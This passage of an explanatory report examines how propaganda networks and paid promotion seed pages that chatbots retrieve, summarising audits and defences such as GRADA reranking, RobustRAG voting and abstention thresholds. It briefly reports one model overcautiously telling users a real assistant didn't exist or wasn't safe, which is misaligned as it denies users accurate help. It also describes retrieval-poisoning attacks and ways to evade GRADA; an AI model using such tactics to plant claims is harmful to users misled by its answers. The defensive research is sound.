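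Five Pravda pages can therefore all come from one Telegram post. If they do, the calculation above gives 25%, not 96%. Even 25% is too high, because a propaganda channel publishes stories that serve its aims whether or not they are true.

Few people visit the sites, so many researchers suspect that the network writes for machines. They call the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims in bulk so that language models absorb them in training or find them in a search. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The test used ten chatbots and 15 false stories that the network had spread, according to The Decoder.

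*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) reports far lower rates. On one day in April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site, and 1% used a Pravda site to support a false claim.

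They attribute much of the gap to NewsGuard's questions, which they describe as obscure and designed to evade safety filters. Their data partly confirm this. All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from narrow questions, 14 of them from NewsGuard's list, and none came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. But the choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and they produced 160 answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from those five questions, the rate for them would be 13%, well short of 33%.

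The rest must come from other differences, such as the chatbots tested, the selection of five stories out of 15, and the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Outsiders can't settle this because NewsGuard released neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules. The audit's lead author, Sadeghi, now at the security company Alethea, still reports the result as about one in three.

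The lower figures have weaknesses too. Thirteen questions are a small sample, however often the researchers repeat them. Averaging over four chatbots also obscures how badly Copilot did, since it gave almost all the answers that cited Pravda. If it gave all 34, that was a third of its 104 answers.

#### Later audits

A change in how often chatbots refuse to answer can look like a change in how easily they are fooled. NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, from Pravda and elsewhere. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the share of responses containing a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. In August 2024 the chatbots answered only 69% of the questions, so the falsehood rate among questions they answered was 18/69, or 26%. About half of the increase therefore came from chatbots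 answering questions they would previously have refused.

In 2026, four organisations published audits with very different results. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in January for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The British think tank Demos tested five models on stories from a sanctioned organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenaries. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* gives the figures. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested two models for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). In November, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published a study of 31,739 answers about elections, which Defence24 summarises in *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence*.

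| Audit | Questions about | Answers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 10 false claims in the news | Repeated the claim | over 28% |
| Demos | 50 stories from one sanctioned organisation | Used its content in a way that could spread the story | 16.6% |
| GDI | Contested topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeated false or contested claims | 70% and 71% |
| NATO centre | Latvia's election, in Russian | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% |

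GDI deliberately looked for data voids, so its 70% applies to the worst case and not to a typical question. The NATO centre counted citations, including those in answers that didn't repeat any falsehood. Demos tested models through developer access, and OpenAI replied that its one model in the test was no longer in use and had never been part of ChatGPT. None of the four studies used a random sample of people's questions, so their results can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user reads Russian propaganda in an answer.

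When questions about the same election were asked in Russian, 34.6% of answers cited a hostile source, compared with only 4% when they were asked in Latvian. The wording of the question also mattered: 80% of answers to a question about discrimination against Russian speakers cited a hostile source, compared with 56.7% of answers to a neutral question about minority-language rights.

Of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources, only 44 went to the Pravda network, far fewer than to established outlets such as the Russian foreign ministry and the state agency Sputnik. An auditor who searched only for Pravda addresses would have missed 99% of these citations. Chatbots can also cite the network's text on other sites. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but later cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform.

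### Deliberate seeding or missing pages

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain their results better than grooming does, because Pravda appeared only where the mainstream press had written little. This is good evidence against the network having changed models' answers in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, since someone trying to influence answers would target those gaps. The researchers note that people can create data voids artificially.

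Leaked documents can establish that someone intended to influence chatbots, but showing that they succeeded takes separate evidence. Bloomberg obtained 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises the plans, which included about 200,000 web pages for Germany and the "training" of six AI platforms. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank, set up by an advertising firm with Israeli government money, whose website published a hundred unsigned reports in nine days. Neither case shows that any chatbot's answers changed.

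Scammers can also exploit a gap in web content that opened by accident. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its official website disappeared, which allowed fraudulent copies of the shop to take its place. Futurism reports that ChatGPT then recommended these copies to people who asked for the retailer's bags.

An auditor can tell which cause explains a particular answer by looking for reliable pages on the same claim in the same language. If there are none, the problem is a lack of coverage on the web. If they exist but the search didn't return them, either retrieval failed or the publisher has blocked the chatbot. If the search returned them but the model still followed the propaganda, the problem is how the model weighs sources. The auditor can also remove the suspect pages from the input and ask again to check whether they caused the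 answer.

Publishers who block crawlers could create such gaps. Suppose that ten pages cover a story, eight from reputable newspapers and two from propaganda sites. If half of the newspapers block the chatbot's crawler, the propaganda share of the available pages rises from 20% to 33%. Newspapers have a financial reason to block crawlers. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%, and at least half of the pages cited in their own data carried advertising.

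The size of this effect is unknown. Xu and colleagues warn that publishers that opted out of AI Overviews may be missing from their data, but they did not count them. At the time of the study, publishers could opt out only with settings that also affected ordinary Google results, which must have discouraged many. If a particular newspaper is missing from the results, an auditor can check its robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. This file is only a clue, because some sites block crawlers by other means.

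### Whether readers open the links

Asked about the shopping test, a Google spokesperson acknowledged that Gemini can be wrong but stressed that it provides links for checking, according to Daily Pakistan. Those links help only if people open them. Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research that found Google users click on fewer results when an AI summary appears and rarely check the summary against its sources. The 38% drop in the randomised experiment is consistent with this, although the experiment measured clicks on ordinary results, not on citations.

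Citations also affect people who never open them. An experiment by Ding and colleagues found that people trust a model's answer more when it has citations. Readers who don't click a link can't tell whether the page it leads to is relevant.

An answer's helpfulness is also a poor guide to the accuracy of its citations. In their 2023 test, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that people rated answers as more useful when their citations were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. They suggest that systems which copied closely from their sources had accurate citations but included sentences that didn't fit the question. The correlation seems to be based on averages for only four systems, all of them old, so current chatbots may not follow the pattern.

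Some answers cite no sources, so the reader has nothing to check. Among the AI Overviews on health, 17.6% of those for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, had no citations, compared with 6.4% of those for low-risk ones. The gap was smaller for short questions, so it is partly due to people typing more detail when they are in a difficult situation.

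## Choosing defences and deciding when to rely on the answer

Few readers open the links under an answer, so much of the protection has to come from the chatbot's builders. They can exclude some sources, reorder the retrieved pages, have the model read each page separately, label the pages, or have the chatbot decline to answer. None of these defences works against every weakness, so builders should audit the system to find where it fails before choosing among them.

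### Excluding or down-weighting sources

A chatbot can't repeat a planted forum comment if its search never returns forums. Zhang and colleagues, who simulated such comments in deep-research agents, tried this defence on Co-STORM. They reran all 176 questions with eight platforms blocked, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, so the simulated comments could no longer reach the agent.

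Co-STORM didn't search further to replace the missing pages. On average, it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A language model graded the reports 4.26 out of 5, down from 4.30. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of quality, but the grade fell by only 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and therefore miss part of what readers lose. For example, a report on cancelling an internet contract can read just as smoothly without a customer's explanation of which menu option reaches a human. Such a loss is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

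Any list of blocked sites has gaps. This one doesn't include a propaganda network's own sites, or Sohu or Toutiao, which carried some of the $14 promotional posts in the Fudan study.

A gentler option is to keep such pages but rank them lower. Liu and colleagues, who ran the Fudan study, suggest limiting how much any one website can contribute to an answer and giving less weight to new user-generated pages. They also suggest watching for signs of a campaign, such as near-identical posts on several sites within minutes, or an account that suddenly changes subject. They tested none of these measures, and they point out that a limit per website could worsen answers to narrow questions when one specialist site has most of the knowledge. Giving less weight to new pages would also delay accurate, urgent ones, such as a customer's warning that a purifier has caught fire.

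### Screening individual texts

Developers can also check each text for signs of manipulation instead of judging the whole website. A common filter uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. It catches older attacks that add near-nonsense strings. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 300 extracts with a planted recommendation and 300 without, all of similar length. The planted texts had lower perplexity because a language model had written them in fluent prose. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore discard honest comments first. Even when the filter was reversed to flag low-perplexity text, the best of three detectors picked out the planted text in only 67.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

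Martinez cites a similar result from another benchmark, in which word and perplexity filters caught most adversarial texts but missed ordinary promotional rewrites in some subject areas.

A language model could judge each extract instead. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, while checking every retrieved page would add 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how many planted texts these checks would catch.

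Checking the finished report didn't help either. Co-STORM's altered reports had an average similarity of 0.86 to the clean reports on the same questions, compared with 0.72 between clean reports on different questions about one topic. A planted recommendation changes only a sentence or two, so the report doesn't stand out. This comparison favours the attacker somewhat, because different questions lead to different reports. But a developer would rarely have a clean version to compare against.

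### Comparing pages with one another

A planted page written to match a question may have little in common with honest pages on the subject. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use this difference to rerank the results. Their method compares every pair of retrieved pages and gives each pair a link, whose strength depends on how similar the pages are to each other and to the question:

link(A, B) = max(similarity(A, B) − 0.4 × [similarity(A, question) + similarity(B, question)], 0)

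In their data, honest pages had an average similarity of 0.82 to one another and 0.35 to planted pages. Suppose each honest page has a similarity of 0.6 to the question, and the planted page has a similarity of 0.9. The link between two honest pages is then 0.82 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.34. The link between an honest page and the planted one comes out at 0.35 − 0.4 × 1.5 = −0.25, which counts as zero.

The method then passes scores along the links, as Google's original PageRank formula did with links between websites. Suppose ten pages each start with a score of 0.1. Each page keeps 15% of it and gets the rest of its final score from the pages it has links with. If nine honest pages have equally strong links, each ends up with 0.1. The planted page has no links, so it ends up with 0.015. The system gives the model only the five pages with the highest scores.

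The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 when the researchers planted one page that began with the question and then gave a false answer.

| Test questions | Gave the planted answer, no defence | With GRADA | Correct without an attack, no defence | With GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |

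The defence lowers accuracy only slightly on the first two sets of questions, but by 14 percentage points on HotpotQA, where a question usually requires facts from several pages. To find out where the Alder's manufacturer has its headquarters, for example, a system might need one page about the purifier and another about the company. The two pages share few words, so the company page can look like an outlier.

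The tests don't show how GRADA would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Two of the four attacks exploited knowledge of the search model, but the researchers didn't design any of them to get round GRADA. Such an attacker could copy an honest review and change only the name of the winner. If that page had a similarity of 0.8 to the honest pages and 0.6 to the question, its links would have a strength of 0.32, almost the same as those between honest pages.

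Zheng and colleagues also planted only one page per question, assuming that a system would first merge near-duplicates. They acknowledge that the method weakens as planted pages increase and that it relies on those pages being a minority. It also rewards agreement even when it comes from copying. Five shops that repeat the Alder's specification sheet would raise one another's scores, while a laboratory with a different measurement might lose its place.

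### Reading each page separately and then voting

When a model reads all pages together, one planted page can influence how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that prevents this by having the model read each page separately. For each page, the model either answers the question or replies that it doesn't know. The system then combines the answers, in the simplest case by majority vote.

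Suppose that a search returns ten pages, three of them planted, and the most common answer wins. If all seven honest pages answer the question, the honest answer wins 7 to 3. If only two of them do, because the other five are about related subjects, the planted answer wins 3 to 2.

However many pages the search returns, an attacker needs only one more page than there are honest pages that answer the question. That might mean eight pages for a well-covered question, but one can be enough in a data void. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that even a person couldn't answer reliably using only a set of pages in which planted ones outnumber useful honest ones.

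If every page gets a vote, votes are also cheap to buy. In the Fudan study, 13 posts cost $14. A system should therefore count independent origins instead of pages, as an auditor does when checking citations, but this requires recognising reworded copies, which is hard.

For free-text answers, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each separate answer, keeps those that appear often enough and has the model write a final answer from them. With the default settings for short answers, a keyword needs to appear in two out of ten answers. If three pages were planted, their keyword would therefore be kept alongside the correct one, and the model would have to choose between them.

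#### A guarantee against attackers who know the defence

Xiang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have often broken defences that withstood known attacks. They therefore worked out which final answers one planted page among ten could produce, whatever its text, and counted a question as safe only if all those answers were correct. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question.

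With the small model Mistral 7B, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly when there was no attack. About half of those correct answers (38% of all questions) were provably safe from a single planted page. In tests of actual attacks, RobustRAG gave the planted answer in at most 15% of cases, while an undefended system gave it in more than 90% under the worst attacks. Most of these tests used 100 questions per set and models that are now old.

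Newer work hasn't gone much further in this respect. *PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several groups of three from the retrieved texts, merges their embeddings into one representation and has the model write its answer from that. In its default test, one of the eight results is a planted text, written with a method from 2024. None of these tests combines a live chatbot with an attacker who knows the defence and has several differently worded pages in the results.

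#### What voting costs

Voting is slow because the model has to answer once for every page. When Zheng and colleagues compared the two defences on GPT-3.5, voting took 12.6 seconds per question and GRADA about one second.

Voting can also lose useful information. Without any attack, it reduced the share of correct answers from 59% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 59% on MS MARCO. GPT-3.5 improved from 64% to 68% on HotpotQA, where one would expect voting to do worst. But Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 11 to 23 points on all three datasets, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

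Voting suits questions with one correct answer better than questions of taste or value, such as which purifier to buy. If ten pages each count as one vote for a purifier, the winner will probably be the brand that most lists mention, which may simply be the best known.

### Separating content from instructions

Training models to ignore commands in retrieved text (see the first section) seems to have worked well. In the recent simulation by Chen, Ren and colleagues, hidden commands succeeded in 0.3% of cases on average across 13 models. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, planted instructions controlled the answers of an undefended GPT-3.5 in 88% to 100% of cases. The two studies used different commands, so training may not explain the whole difference. Still, a defence that mainly stops commands adds less to a current model than the GPT-3.5 results suggest.

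Martinez also recommends limiting what retrieved pages can influence. A page might be allowed to supply a price, for example, but not to affect which tools the chatbot uses or which other sources it reads.

Neither measure does much against false claims. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, pages without commands changed far more answers than hidden commands did.

### Labelling sources and commercial interests

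A system could attach a label such as "manufacturer", "forum user" or "independent laboratory" to each page before the model reads it. Models respond to such information, but not always sensibly. After reading a note that three reports reprinted one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected even true claims. Clearer guidance may work better. It helped one model when Zhang, Jiang and Lu organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing them. Developers can also train a model to ignore repetition, as described earlier.

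The system has to assign the labels itself, since anyone can write "verified" on a page. It will make mistakes when it labels whole websites, because a site like YouTube hosts both broadcasters and anonymous accounts.

Commercial interest is harder to detect than source type. Liu and colleagues note that an answer normally shows only a page's address, not who paid for the page or why its author wrote it. Google requires publishers to mark paid links as "sponsored" or "nofollow" in the page's code, and a chatbot could keep these marks when it reduces the page to text. But they do not cover paid praise, and a dishonest publisher can leave them out.

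It would be easier to check whether the company that owns a website sells one of the products the site ranks. This would identify many of the sellers' own lists, but would miss lists that sellers had paid someone else to publish.

Labels can also help the reader. Liu and colleagues propose warnings when an answer's citations are unusually new, come mostly from one place or come from sites where anyone can publish. They haven't tested whether readers would act on the warnings. Since few people open the links, a warning such as "according to the manufacturer" probably belongs in the sentence that makes the claim.

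### Declining to answer

A vote can produce an answer even when hardly any page addresses the question. One remedy is to set a minimum. Suppose that a chatbot may answer only if at least five of ten retrieved pages agree:

| Retrieved pages | Simple majority | At least five pages must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 7 honest, 3 planted | Honest answer | Honest answer |
| 2 honest, 3 planted, 5 silent | Planted answer | No answer |
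| 2 honest, 8 silent | Honest answer | No answer |
| 2 honest, 6 planted, 2 silent | Planted answer | Planted answer |

In the second row, the minimum prevents a false answer. In the third, it blocks a correct one, and in the fourth, it fails because the attacker has published enough pages to meet it. Where to set the minimum depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Two reviews are enough for a chatbot to suggest a café, but it should require more sources before suggesting a dose of medicine.

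Companies reveal little about how their chatbots make this choice. India TV reports that some chatbots now add warnings, flag low-confidence answers or skip questionable sites, but that OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain their defences against spam. The tests in earlier sections found both too little caution and too much. Most small models rarely chose "Can't be answered", while Claude Sonnet 4.6 told users that a real AI assistant didn't exist or wasn't safe.

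An auditor should therefore test both questions that reliable pages answer and questions that they don't, and report both kinds of error. Otherwise, a chatbot that refuses everything could get a perfect score by being tested only on the second group. When reliable pages don't answer a question, a chatbot can often do better than just refusing by saying what is missing, for example that it found only the manufacturer's figure for the Alder's noise.

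### Action by search engines, forums and regulators

Search companies can remove manipulative pages before any chatbot reads them. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies apply to all of its search, including AI answers (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 2026). Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google can lower the rank of sites that break the policies or remove them from the results, either automatically or after a human review.

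The rules already covered hidden text, sites that impersonate a business and pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings. Google applies the rule on mass-produced pages to AI answers too, and tells website owners that publishing many pages doesn't make a site better or more relevant.

The policy covers only Google's own products. ChatGPT's search mostly retrieved pages outside Google's top 50, so a penalty from Google may not affect whether ChatGPT uses a page.

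#### Enforcement

Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, uses the deep-research study to explain why Google will struggle to stop manipulation at the source. One planted comment can sit in a thread of honest ones, and if Google demotes the thread, readers lose the honest comments too. Google counts spammy forum posts as spam and acknowledges in its policies that site owners are often unaware of them. Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, reports that Google added another category of user-generated spam to its guidelines in October.

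Some signs suggest that Google's answers have changed. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports the search consultant's measurements on 100 software questions. Besides the 38% fall in citations, Ray found that 83% of the AI answers that cited a seller's self-ranking list did not recommend the seller. The figure in Ray's April to June study was 69%, though the two figures may not count the same lists.

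Google released four spam updates in 2026, but the data can't show whether they caused the change, because cited sources also change from week to week for other reasons. Ray also advises companies that Google has penalised, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

#### Forum moderation

Moderators can delete a planted comment without harming the rest of the thread, but how well this works depends on the community. Zhang and colleagues cite research finding that Reddit communities with well-established rules moderated misinformation more, while others kept upvoting low-credibility sources. They also mention the "Zhemao hoaxes", in which one editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. A chatbot shouldn't treat a page's age, or the fact that nobody has deleted it, as proof that someone has checked it.

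#### Disclosure and paid placement

Consumer law covers part of the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on fake reviews forbids a company from presenting a review site it controls as independent. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans undisclosed payment for a higher rank in product search results. Both rules fit badly when a seller pays an agency to publish an article and a chatbot repeats it without payment. The seller and the agency may have broken a rule, but the reader of the answer still sees no disclosure. Martinez warns that sponsored content can influence AI answers in this way without the labels that ordinary advertising carries.

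### Whether strict filters favour large companies

Martinez objects to most of these defences. A strict filter against promotion may penalise small publishers that honestly describe their own products. These publishers have no long record to show that they are reliable, and they may lose most of their visitors if they lose a few citations.

A filter that catches most planted pages can still remove far more honest ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages are planted, and a filter catches 90% of the planted pages but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It removes 90 planted pages and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of the removed pages are honest. If the filter is most likely to flag new and little-known sites, they will bear most of that loss.

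But having no filter also favours some publishers. As Martinez points out, lax rules benefit whoever can produce the most pages, and a small testing site can't compete with an agency that publishes thousands. A filter that simply favoured popular websites, though, could let planted posts through and keep honest small publishers out. In the Fudan study, the planted articles reached chatbots through popular platforms, while a self-hosted site still hadn't been cited after 40 posts.

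Developers can reduce the harm by acting on conduct instead of size, for example by looking for coordinated copies, and by ranking doubtful pages lower instead of removing them. Publishers also need a way to appeal. Google's policy on outside content that exploits a site's reputation offers a model. For users in the European Economic Area, Google applies no manual penalties under this policy, but it may rank the disputed section separately from the rest of the site. It also promises quicker and more detailed replies to appeals there, and publishers can take disputes to mediation.

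Whether this answers the objection depends on the filter's errors. A builder can measure them by running the filter on honest pages from small and large publishers and comparing how often it flags each group. Without those figures, a small publisher has no reason to accept that the filter is fair.

### When to use an answer, open its sources or look elsewhere

Users can't add these defences to a commercial chatbot, but they can decide how much checking an answer needs. That depends on the harm a mistake would cause, how well reliable pages cover the topic, whether someone gains from a particular answer, and how easily the user can check it. A primary source is where a claim originates, such as a law, a laboratory's test report or a shop's current price.

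| Question | Stakes | Coverage | Outside interest | Checking | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to get a stain out of an old towel | Low | Good | Weak | Easy, by trying it | Use the answer as it is | Judgement |
| A museum's opening hours today | Low | Good | Weak | Easy | Open the cited page | Judgement |
| Which air purifier to buy for a bedroom | Medium | Good | Strong, commercial | Possible, through published tests | Open the sources and find an independent test | Evidence on sellers' lists |
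| Which purifier under $80 suits a damp bedroom with two cats | Medium | Thin | Strong, commercial | Hard | Treat the answer as a list of names and go to a test report for each | Evidence on data voids |
| Where to buy a brand's products abroad | Medium | Mixed | Strong, commercial | Easy | Start from the brand's main website | Evidence on risky shops |
| When a tax return is due | High | Good | Weak | Easy | Go to the tax authority | Judgement |
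| Whether a symptom needs treatment | High | Good | Varies | Hard for a layperson | Ask a doctor or an official health service | Evidence on health answers |
| Who was responsible for a disputed event, in a language with few independent media | High | Thin | Strong, political | Hard | Go to original documents or first-hand reporting | Evidence on propaganda |

In the rows marked "evidence", studies have measured how often answers of that kind go wrong or rely on doubtful pages. Even in those rows, as in all the others, how much checking the risk justifies is a judgement. If a question falls between two rows, the stricter one is safer, especially when the user can't undo the decision.

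One answer can also contain claims that belong in different rows. If a chatbot recommends the Alder because it costs $89, runs at 24 decibels and helps with asthma, the shop's page is enough to confirm the price. The noise level needs a measurement by someone who doesn't sell the purifier, because the manufacturer is a primary source for what it promises but not for how the machine performs. The asthma claim needs confirmation from a doctor or published medical guidance, even if the chatbot was right about the other two.
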